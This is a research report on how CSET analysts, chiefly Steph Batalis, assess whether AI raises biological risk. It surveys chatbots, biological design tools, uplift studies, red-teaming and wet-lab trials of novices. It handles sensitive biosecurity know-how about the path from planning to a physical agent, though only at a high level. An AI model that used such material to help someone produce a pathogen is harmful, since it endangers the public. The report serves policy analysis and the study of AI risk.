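# CSET analysts' assessments of AI and biological risk

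## CSET and its work on biological risk

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Its staff study how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence, affect national and international security, and write mainly for US policymakers. Since 2023 a few of them have also written about AI and biological risk (biorisk), which is the chance that a disease-causing organism or a biological poison harms people, whether through an attack, a laboratory accident or a natural outbreak. Steph Batalis, CSET's main author on the subject, argues that people can cause such harm without AI, and that finding information differs from succeeding in a laboratory. She concludes that governments should spread safeguards along the whole path from idea to outbreak and treat controls on AI models as one safeguard among many.

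### The center and its funders

Georgetown opened CSET in early 2019 within its Walsh School of Foreign Service. The first director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Dewey Murdick, the center's first director of data science, later took over. CSET says its purpose is to provide policymakers with analysis of emerging technologies and their security implications. Within a few years it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Biotechnology is one of its three main subjects, along with AI and advanced computing.

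CSET's launch money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mostly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* grant page lists the grant as $55 million over five years, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Open Philanthropy is CSET's main funder, and it wrote in its *AI Program Update* (2025) that the "vast majority" of the work its AI program funds still aims to reduce catastrophic risk. In November 2025 it announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

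Three more grants followed: $8 million in January 2021, $38.9 million in August 2021, and then $3.33 million for a project on the extent and risks of dual-use research in the biosciences (research that could serve good or harmful ends). The last grant is the most relevant to this report, and Open Philanthropy made it under its biosecurity program, not its AI program. Together with the earlier grant, these total about $105 million, which is consistent with CSET's figure of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

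CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of more than $10 million. Several donors have a commercial stake in AI. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave between $1 million and $10 million, and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gave between $200,000 and $500,000. Microsoft, Apple and Scale AI each gave less than $200,000, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000.

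CSET's funding could bias its biorisk papers in two opposite directions, though it doesn't settle much about whether they are right. A funder that fears AI catastrophe might like papers that play up the danger from AI, while AI companies might like papers that point policymakers toward DNA sellers and laboratories instead. The first concern fits CSET's biorisk work badly, since its best-known claim is that AI is only part of the problem. The second fits a little better, but the companies have given far less than Open Philanthropy, and Batalis does recommend safeguards on AI models. Open Philanthropy was also cautious about regulating AI too early. When it explained the 2019 grant, it listed as a risk that CSET might attract "premature regulatory attention" to AI, and said it believed the center shared its caution.

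It is not entirely clear whether a CSET paper represents the views of its author or of the institution. CSET says that it does not advocate for policies, but that its publications "may include researchers' assessment of actions that would promote security interests". That wording attributes the judgments to the researchers, and Batalis is the sole author of the two main biorisk papers. But in one of them she writes "our assessment" and credits its tables to "CSET Analysis", and the center submits comments to government agencies under its own name. "CSET's position" on biorisk is best understood as shorthand for what a handful of named analysts, mostly Batalis, have argued.

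### The analysts

Batalis is a biochemist by training. According to CSET, her doctorate at Wake Forest University's School of Medicine focused on structural and computational biophysics, and she worked on economic and workforce development at the North Carolina Biotechnology Center before joining CSET. Much of her other writing there concerns vaccine manufacturing, the biotech workforce and research funding. This background shows in the biorisk papers, which discuss at length what laboratory work involves and how restrictions would burden ordinary researchers.

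Vikram Venkatram, Batalis's most frequent co-author on AI and biosecurity, has a policy background. He holds a master's degree in security studies and an undergraduate minor in biology, both from Georgetown, and previously worked on biosecurity and biohazard response, according to CSET's *Vikram Venkatram* page. Caroline Schuerger led the center's August 2023 study of gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger traits), with Batalis among her co-authors. CSET's *Biotech* page now lists three people: Batalis, Venkatram and the data scientist Katherine Quinn.

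Matthew Walsh contributed from outside CSET. He listed a Johns Hopkins University address on his own paper about AI and biological risk, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024). He also wrote a journal article on DNA orders with Batalis, Schuerger and Gigi Gronvall, and reviewed both of Batalis's main papers before publication. He brought outside expertise to those reviews, but he had already worked with her on the same questions. Alexander Titus and James Diggans also reviewed the second paper.

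### Basic terms

A pathogen is a microbe, such as a virus or a bacterium, that causes disease. A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces. A toxin harms only the people exposed to it, but a pathogen can multiply inside a person and sometimes pass to others, so it can cause harm on a larger scale. CSET's analysts mostly write about pathogens and toxins that affect humans. Batalis (2024) acknowledges in *Anticipating Biological Risk* that this focus leaves out crop and livestock diseases, among other harms.

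Living things carry their genetic instructions in DNA, and some viruses carry theirs in a related molecule, RNA. Both are chains of chemical units, which scientists write as a string of letters called a sequence. Researchers routinely use custom DNA synthesis, in which a customer sends a company a sequence as text and receives the physical molecule in return. Policymakers care about it because it is one of the points where a digital design becomes a physical object. In synthesis screening, sellers check what a customer orders and who the customer is. They check more closely if the order contains a sequence of concern, which is one that could help make a pathogen or toxin harmful.

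People use the phrase "gain-of-function research" both broadly and narrowly. Broadly, it covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, which biologists do for many ordinary reasons, including vaccine design. Narrowly, it covers experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people, and the political argument is about these. Batalis uses the narrow sense when she discusses government oversight in *AI and Biorisk*, referring to research that "modifies pathogens to be more dangerous".

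She also separates two kinds of AI tool. A chatbot is a general-purpose language model that answers questions in plain language by predicting plausible sequences of words based on its training text. A biological design tool (BDT) is an AI model that predicts, simulates or designs biological molecules or systems. Scientists use BDTs to design protein-based medicines, for instance, or to predict which new variants of a virus will escape existing immunity. The usual worry is that chatbots could instruct a beginner and that BDTs could help a trained scientist make something worse than what already exists. A year later, Batalis and Venkatram (2024), in *RFI Response*, added autonomous experimental platforms, which are AI systems that operate laboratory equipment themselves.

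Almost everything in this field is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge or tool can serve good and harmful purposes. Batalis and Venkatram give the example of an AI model that makes proteins more stable. The physics of stability is the same for a common research protein, a medicine and a toxin, so a model that can stabilize the first two can also stabilize the third. A regulator therefore learns very little by asking whether a biological AI model is dual-use, since the answer is always yes.

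Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. If a chatbot answers every question correctly, but people with a search engine get just as far in the same time, the uplift is zero. Batalis and Venkatram describe uplift studies as experiments in which testers attempt a task with and without the model, and they distinguish two effects these studies could detect. The model might let people reach a harmful result more quickly or efficiently ("lowering the barrier"), reach a more dangerous result ("raising the ceiling"), or both.

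Two more distinctions recur in CSET's work. Batalis distinguishes novices, whom she calls "scientifically naive" and who have little or no scientific knowledge or laboratory experience, from experts, whom she calls "scientifically knowledgeable" and who understand research techniques. She also divides the path to harm into two phases. In the planning phase, someone chooses an aim, gathers information and may design something. In the physical phase, they acquire materials, make the agent and release it, deliberately or by accident. Model safeguards, such as filtering training data, refusing requests, limiting access or monitoring use, act mostly on the planning phase. Layered safeguards place several imperfect barriers at different steps in both phases, so that no single barrier has to stop every threat.

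### The concern of 2023

CSET's biology analysts were already working on oversight of risky pathogen research when the policy debate turned to what chatbots might do. US officials were reconsidering that oversight after the COVID-19 pandemic. A federal advisory board recommended changes in March 2023, Schuerger's gain-of-function study came out in August, and CSET responded to the White House science office's September request for public comments. The analysts' months of work on oversight gaps unrelated to AI probably help explain why Batalis stresses those gaps so much in her later papers.

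On July 25, 2023, the Senate held a hearing entitled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, cites the written testimony for the hearing by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *The Washington Post* reported that AI leaders had warned Congress that AI could be used to create bioweapons. Batalis cites a more dramatic headline, about friendly chatbots designing bioweapons for criminals "within years", as an example of the claim that untrained people would have access to such weapons within three years.

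Governments responded in the fall. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for an assessment of how AI could increase biorisk and for screening of synthetic DNA orders in federally funded research. Two days later the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit, for which it had prepared a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models. Batalis opens her December explainer by citing the order, the summit and the testimony as the reason for writing it.

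The next month, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had set up to advise it, published a white paper on AI and biological risks. NSCEB (2024) credits the explainer as the source of some of its material and also cites Batalis's op-ed in *Foreign Policy*.

### The writings in order of date

Two of the CSET publications on AI and biorisk are full analyses, the 2023 explainer (about twelve pages of text) and the 2024 toolkit (about thirty). The journal article and the reply to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, are shorter but substantial. The rest are blog posts, op-eds and remarks to journalists.

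- November 5, 2023: "Can Chatbots Help You Build a Bioweapon?", an op-ed by Batalis in *Foreign Policy*, which CSET summarizes on its site.
- November 16, 2023: "Breaking Down the Biden AI EO", a blog post by Batalis and Venkatram on DNA screening in the executive order.
- December 2023: *AI and Biorisk: An Explainer*, by Batalis, a full analysis of what AI changes and for whom.
- December 27, 2023: "Safeguarding Mail-Order DNA Synthesis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", a six-page article by Batalis, Schuerger, Gronvall and Walsh in the journal *Applied Biosafety*.
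- July 2024: "180 Days After the Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence", a blog post on what the order had so far meant for biotechnology.
- December 3, 2024: *Anticipating Biological Risk*, by Batalis, a full analysis that matches policy options to each step on the path to harm.
- December 3, 2024: the nine-page reply to NIST by Batalis and Venkatram, mostly on how to test biological and chemical AI models.
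- April 2025: an op-ed by Batalis and Venkatram in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the difficulties of screening DNA orders, which CSET lists among its biotechnology pieces.
- December 10, 2025: a second *Bulletin* op-ed by the same pair, on stronger and more adaptable safeguards; the notice is CSET's *Use all the tools of the trade* (2025).
- 2026: comments by Batalis in *TIME* on AI companies' decisions to restrict access to their most capable models, among them GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, as CSET reports.
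- August 11, 2026: comments by Batalis in *The Washington Post* on AI-generated viruses, their medical uses and their possible misuse; the notice is CSET's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026).

Both full analyses are therefore older than any AI model of 2025 or 2026. The explainer is more likely to be out of date, because Batalis explicitly limits it to the tools of fall 2023 and does not consider what more capable ones might do. Her claims about what chatbots and BDTs cannot yet do could have stopped being true within months. Newer models do not affect her account of what people can do without AI, or most of the toolkit, which is largely about laboratories, suppliers and public health.

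## What CSET says AI changes, and for whom

In her 2023 explainer, Batalis first asks what harm people could already do without AI, then what more they could do with a chatbot or a biological design tool (BDT). This order keeps her from blaming AI for dangers that already existed. She then sorts the possible cases by the user's expertise, whether the pathogen or toxin is new, and whether the user means to do harm.

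The sorting matters because a policy that works in one case can be useless in another. She gives the example of the safety conditions that the government can attach to federal research grants. These should make accidents less likely in the laboratories it funds, but they are unlikely to affect someone planning an attack alone, who probably wouldn't apply for a grant.

### The starting point without AI

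According to Batalis, experts can already make known pathogens and toxins and modify them to be more dangerous. Scientists publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and many techniques an attacker could misuse are routine in biology.

She is more careful about novices. They can easily find basic biology, but making a biological agent takes both information and success in the laboratory. She expects novices to attempt known agents, because a new or modified one requires a deeper understanding of viruses, immunity and experimental method. Her *Foreign Policy* op-ed a month earlier had a similar theme. CSET says it suggests, among other things, that policymakers consider how accessible scientific knowledge is beyond chatbots.

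To show what beginners can learn, Batalis surveyed four sources:

- Advanced Placement (AP) Biology, a demanding high-school course
- iGEM, a global competition in which student teams engineer living systems
- training for workers who manufacture medicines
- free material on the internet

She checked each source against six topics, such as bacterial cell biology, DNA cloning and biosafety, and marked whether people learn only the theory or also practice the procedures.

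Many people get some practice. AP Biology students do laboratory exercises, including genetically modifying bacteria, and 237,338 students took the exam in 2022. More than 75,000 people have competed in iGEM, though teams need special permission to produce viruses, and some viruses are off-limits. Manufacturing workers probably get the most useful practice, because they learn to carry out procedures to strict quality standards. Online videos can reach far more people (one on DNA mutations had over 2 million views), but viewers mostly watch the work rather than practice it.

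This is good evidence that basic biology isn't secret, but much weaker evidence that novices can cause harm. People usually get real practice under supervision, in a classroom, a competition or a factory. They also stop being novices as they train. Someone who has finished a manufacturing certificate, for example, no longer fits Batalis's definition of a novice. And she counts how many people take part, not how many become competent at anything an attacker would need.

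### What chatbots add

The table gives Batalis's conclusions as of fall 2023.

| | No AI | Chatbot | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | Can find the basic science; likelier to attempt a known agent; may fail in the laboratory | May find information more easily, mostly about known agents | Unlikely to use one successfully |
| **Expert** | Can make known agents and modify them | Saves time on routine tasks | Could design something more dangerous, with less laboratory work |

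A novice without a chatbot has to find sources, choose between them, learn the vocabulary and combine everything into a plan. Batalis thinks a chatbot could make this easier, largely because the user wouldn't need to know the scientific terms. But she considered it unclear whether chatbots had any advantage over an internet search. An early assessment found that they could identify potential pandemic pathogens and ways to acquire them, but it did not show how far people would have got with a search engine. Nobody checks a chatbot's answers for accuracy, either. A year later, in the toolkit, Batalis still wrote that much of what chatbots offer is widely available elsewhere, and attributed their appeal to "perceived ease of use". NSCEB's white paper drew a related distinction when it urged developers to think early about guardrails against new insights, as opposed to information people can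 already get.

Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, sees a bigger change. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he contrasted typing a question and getting synthesized information with "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces. This seems right, and Batalis's own description of the novice's search supports it. Even when information is public, a particular beginner might fail to find it, recognize that it matters or put it together correctly.

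Experts gain less, because they already know the vocabulary and basic concepts. Batalis expects them to use chatbots to find specialized papers or check calculations, which saves time without fundamentally changing what they can do. She also thinks chatbots are most useful for known agents, because the text they are trained on describes existing work. A user could still brainstorm with a chatbot about possible modifications.

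Chatbots could also cause accidents without any attacker. A chatbot might leave out protective equipment or containment, combine steps that don't belong together, or invent a procedure. It might also give an answer that is technically accurate but lacks scientific context. Batalis cites an experiment in which a language model, asked for a new cancer therapy, recommended a compound related to those in cannabis. The researchers suspected that the model got the idea from the many unverified claims online about cannabis cures. An expert would probably notice such a mistake, so the accident risk is presumably highest for beginners who trust the answer.

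Her last point about chatbots is that some people who had assumed biological weapons were out of reach might try to make one if they believe chatbots make it easy, even if that belief is false. She mentions this only briefly. Uplift studies can't detect an increase in the number of people who decide to try, because they include only people who have agreed to attempt a task. Alarming headlines about AI bioweapons could also slightly increase the risk by spreading the belief.

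### What design tools add

BDTs mostly help experts. A user has to choose a biological system to target, pick a suitable tool, set it up properly, judge which of its predictions are worth pursuing, and then make and test the molecule. Batalis argues that an expert who can do all this could benefit at every stage, because BDTs detect patterns that people would find slowly or not at all. This reduces the number of candidates to test. BDTs could make known agents easier to produce or harder to detect, but she thinks they may matter most for designing new or modified agents.

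In 2023 she judged that novices were unlikely to use BDTs successfully, but said this would change if a chatbot could understand a request in plain language, run the right BDT, explain the results, and then either write laboratory instructions or control the equipment. Early systems of this kind could only give instructions or complete single steps, required programming skill, or dealt with simpler chemistry tasks.

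AI systems have since become considerably better at the computer part of this. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, tested seven leading models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with software themselves. All seven could identify suitable tools for particular functions, and many scored at or near 80%, but they did worse when the questions described a realistic design problem. The agents could also operate two biological tools, but most couldn't do so consistently, and adding biological detail to the request didn't reliably help. Closed models often refused, or a filter blocked the request.

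So the assessment "unlikely to use one successfully" is out of date for the first steps, at least when the AI system cooperates. Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, and newer models are probably more reliable. But they ran their experiments entirely on computers, so the results don't show that a novice could make anything an agent designed.

Other groups still use a version of Batalis's grid. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on an expert meeting at which some participants worried that general-purpose models would spread knowledge to more people, while others worried that BDTs would increase what sophisticated actors can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* also separates lower barriers from a higher ceiling of harm, but it attributes both effects to agents and biological tools working together. This is a problem for the grid,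 because chatbots and BDTs no longer belong in separate columns if a chatbot can operate a BDT for its user.

### From a plan to a physical agent

Batalis's 2024 toolkit distinguishes information from laboratory capability by dividing the path to harm into a planning phase and a physical phase. She maps deliberate attacks and research accidents onto the same basic path to match policy options to each step. Real projects are less linear, since people often return to planning after a failed experiment.

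A digital design can't harm anyone until someone makes it, and even a finished pathogen has to get out of its test tube or a suitable laboratory and reach a susceptible person. Every AI-designed threat therefore has to pass through physical steps where governments and suppliers can intervene without knowing whether the plan involved AI.

Many designs stop working in the physical phase. Batalis explains that experiments can give very different results in test tubes, cells and whole animals, and that a BDT that learned from one kind of data may fail on another. She notes that over 90% of new drugs fail in human trials even after promising results in the laboratory and in animals. She also cites a study in which a mutation strengthened a virus in cell culture but weakened it in living organisms. The drug comparison probably overstates the difficulty for an attacker, since a drug has to be safe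 and effective, while a weapon only has to do harm.

The virus study came from CSET's earlier work on gain-of-function research. For *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues used a machine-learning classifier to find about 7,000 papers, published between 2000 and mid-2022, that probably described experiments making pathogens more or less able to cause disease. Experts then checked a representative sample of 488. About 29% of the papers included both kinds of result, and nearly twice as many papers described weakening a pathogen as strengthening one. Schuerger and colleagues concluded that researchers can't always predict whether an experiment will strengthen or weaken a pathogen.

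The 29% figure doesn't measure how often scientists were surprised, because a team may plan to produce both stronger and weaker versions. The individual studies provide better support, including several in which researchers deleted a gene to find out what it did. In another, researchers changed a fungus to learn how it resists drugs. Some of the new strains didn't grow in mice at all, while others grew faster than the original. The sample also leaves out unpublished work and papers in languages other than English. Even so, the study is strong evidence for Batalis's point about the world without AI. It documents two decades of scientists altering pathogens, about a fifth of the time with older methods that don't require gene editing.

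Unpredictability makes attacks harder but accidents more likely. An attacker can't rely on an untested design, and a careful researcher trying to weaken a pathogen might strengthen it by mistake. According to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), biological models were still unreliable on cases unlike their training data, particularly the effects of viral mutations. But some designs do work. Guerra (2026) pointed out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists had recently used AI to produce novel viruses. A low success rate also matters less for someone who can make and test many designs, which again favors experts.

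### A novice and a virologist

Suppose a novice and a trained virologist each decide to cause an outbreak. Without AI, the novice would probably choose a known pathogen and spend a long time reading about it. A chatbot could shorten the reading and produce a plan that looks complete, but the novice might not notice wrong or missing steps. In 2023 a biological design tool (BDT) would have been little use to the novice, but by 2026 an AI agent might run one, with patchy results. With or without these tools, the novice would still have to obtain materials and do delicate work without any practice, and might well fail or have an accident.

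The virologist could already do much of the work without AI, and may have a laboratory and a plausible reason to order supplies. A chatbot would save some time. A biological design tool could help more by suggesting modifications that the virologist might never have found. Many would fail when tested, but the virologist could recognize the failures and try again.

On this account, chatbots most help the people least able to carry out an attack, while BDTs most help a small group who were already dangerous. An individual virologist seems more worrying than an individual novice, but there are vastly more novices, and the grid contains no numbers for either group.

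### The main objection

AI could increase the number of people capable of a biological attack, or improve the odds of success for those who try, even though people can already cause biological harm without it. Similarly, people committed fraud long before email existed, but email made it easier.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to quantify this for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. The estimate covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the number of people who could engineer viruses would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of such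 an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year, and the inputs depend heavily on judgment. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. A sixfold or sevenfold increase is still large, and it is compatible with Batalis's claim that the risk exists without AI.

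She gave her best reply in early 2026, when she told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. She added that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge prevents them.

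The point about intent is correct but doesn't answer the objection. Righetti already assumes that only about 0.3 in a million biology PhDs with laboratory training would try in a given year, and that people with bachelor's degrees would try at a tenth of that rate. Even at such low rates, there would be more attempts if AI made many more people capable. Righetti also doubles the rate for bachelor's graduates in the AI scenario, which fits Batalis's suggestion that AI might draw in new people. Batalis's stronger point is that there have been too few attacks to show that knowledge is the barrier, but that is also too few to rule it out.

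Batalis also never claimed that AI would go on adding little. Her explainer covers only the tools of fall 2023, while Righetti's estimate applies to AI systems that cross a future threshold, so both can be right. The more defensible version of Batalis's argument is that existing gaps in biosecurity need attention however much AI adds. Her evidence supports that version well, but it doesn't support treating AI's contribution as small in 2026.

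### "Even for non-experts"

The first key takeaway on the explainer's web page is that "biorisk is already possible without AI, even for non-experts". Batalis argues that people don't need AI to get the foundational information and resources to cause harm. But in the full text she cautions that a lack of hands-on training could limit a novice's success. Both statements can be true, because "possible" is a weak claim and "biological harm" covers everything from one poisoned person to a pandemic. A novice might manage something small with an existing toxin. Nothing in her survey shows that a novice could make a dangerous virus, so if readers have pandemics in mind, the takeaway goes further than her evidence.

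The caution matters more for judging AI. If novices could already succeed, AI would add little, and the existing danger would be much worse than the rarity of attacks suggests. If lack of practice stops them, a chatbot that only supplies information leaves the main barrier in place, but one that could coach a beginner through laboratory work would start to remove it. Transformer described a trial with 153 novices in which a model from mid-2025 did not significantly help.

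## Does AI help with laboratory work as well as information?

A chatbot can answer a laboratory question correctly without helping the person who asked. Batalis and Venkatram based much of their December 2024 reply to NIST on this distinction. Evaluators can measure whether a model produces a particular output ("is it capable?") or whether having the model helps someone, including someone malicious ("is it useful?"). These questions need different tests, and the results of either are easy to overinterpret.

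### What each test measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Batalis and Venkatram compare it to a school exam, where a student can get a high mark without being able to apply the subject elsewhere. The questions can also leak into a model's training data, and a benchmark stops being informative once every model scores near the top. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks for biorisk quickly reached that point. It also thought the questions in WMDP, one of CSET's two example benchmarks, often resembled those in a science quiz.

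In red-teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards or make it misbehave. This tests the safeguards, but what the testers extract might not have helped anyone. Uplift studies come closer to measuring usefulness. Batalis, Walsh and Sarah Carter, the three speakers on a June 2024 CSET panel, all said that studies should test what people can do both with and without AI.

Uplift studies are hard to interpret because participants differ so much. In 2024, RAND asked people to plan a biological attack on paper, and their expertise probably affected the results more than access to a chatbot did. Batalis and Venkatram also questioned whether someone who can write a plan can carry it out.

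Biological design tools are even harder to test. If an evaluator asks the protein-stabilizing model only to stabilize a toxin and it fails, it might be bad at toxins in particular or at stabilizing any protein. The evaluator can't tell which without also testing harmless proteins. A success is hardly more informative, because the physics is the same for toxins and harmless proteins, so any good model of this type should succeed. A test that covers only harmful outputs therefore mostly measures whether the model works. Even with harmless tasks for comparison, evaluators may find no separate dangerous capability to measure for a property like stability.

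### The case that models now supply expertise

In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, saw a larger threat from chatbots. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warned that they could soon "drastically lower the informational barriers for planning and executing biological attacks", relying heavily on the developers' own assessments. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In an Anthropic trial of planning and acquisition, one employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91%, above the 80% threshold that the company would consider a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. The average participant scored below the threshold.

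SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* went further in mid-2026. It says that tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting used to require judgment that people developed over years of training, but that models now make "components of expert biological judgment widely available, cheap, and on demand". The best-known evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped create and which contains questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

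These views are closer to Batalis's than they sound. CSIS's claim is about information, and SecureBio accepts that harm in biology "requires physical execution". The disagreement is about how much laboratory skill consists of information that can be written down. Working out why an experiment failed, for example, usually counts as practical expertise, but a chatbot can offer a written diagnosis.

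Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make this argument for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing undocumented failures takes years to learn. They also think that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills. Their evidence comes from biology graduates and iGEM students, most of whom learn with teachers and equipment provided, so it has the same weakness as Batalis's survey of beginners. But if they are right about which skills take years to learn, those are the skills a good chatbot is most likely to supply.

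There was much less evidence for this when CSET published its toolkit. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research that same month in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that it did not support the popular concerns. They found four studies of chatbots. Only one, with 9 to 12 students, reported a clear potential for uplift, and it had no internet-only comparison. RAND's study of 45 people and an OpenAI study of 100 both had one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full statistics. Several of the reviewers worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in the answer, but their reading of the evidence was fair at the time. The studies tested models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 and involved no laboratory work.

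### Running design tools and explaining results

In 2023, Batalis set out the conditions for novices to benefit from BDTs, which range from running the tools to controlling the equipment. Newer evidence is relevant to each of these conditions.

AI agents now partly meet the condition about running the tools, as the RAND experiments of June 2026 showed. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025), a researcher at SecureBio, described models that write working scripts for biological tasks and use AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Cai's team had also checked some AI-generated protocols in a real laboratory. This is evidence of capability, but showing usefulness would require comparing novices who request a design through an agent with novices who try to run the tool themselves.

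Models can help novices to understand and solve biological problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and switched between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and they mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

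The novices also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may favor the novices. More surprisingly, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Some novices must have failed to ask for the model's best answer or to recognize it. This is the gap between capability and usefulness that CSET described, but the benefit to novices was still very large.

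People with more training also seem to benefit, at least in writing protocols. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, reported a trial with PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on protocols for catastrophic scenarios, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although even the best plans had flaws.

Explaining the results of a real experiment is messier, because images may be ambiguous and measurements may conflict. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data. OpenAI reported improvement between its recent models but listed areas where they still fall short.

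### Guiding a novice at the bench

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran an early pilot in which ten novices did laboratory work, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and the others with only the internet (Romero-Severson et al., 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). The pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

The trial of 153 novices, run by the nonprofit Active Site, is much more informative. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with only the internet. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, though half came from biological fields. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques.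 Together, the tasks modeled how someone would produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Luca Righetti, whose estimate of the risk from bioterrorism appears above, was a senior author, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also progressed further through the intermediate steps, doing better on 21 of the 22 that Hong and colleagues tracked.

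The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than expected, so it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. A modest benefit seems most likely to me, and a very large one looks unlikely for these models and users.

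Forecasters had expected much better results. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both the benefit of AI and what novices could do without it. The novices' weaker performance supports Batalis's caution that novices may fail in the laboratory. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which supports Jia and colleagues' claim that people can pick up basic skills in weeks.

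Such capable models may have helped so little partly because people learn manual work better by watching it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. Bad advice also mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They focused on the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right components and method on a computer before starting the laboratory work.

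The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 began their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, failures that looked like poor laboratory technique were often due to a lack of information, although most people with a workable plan still failed.

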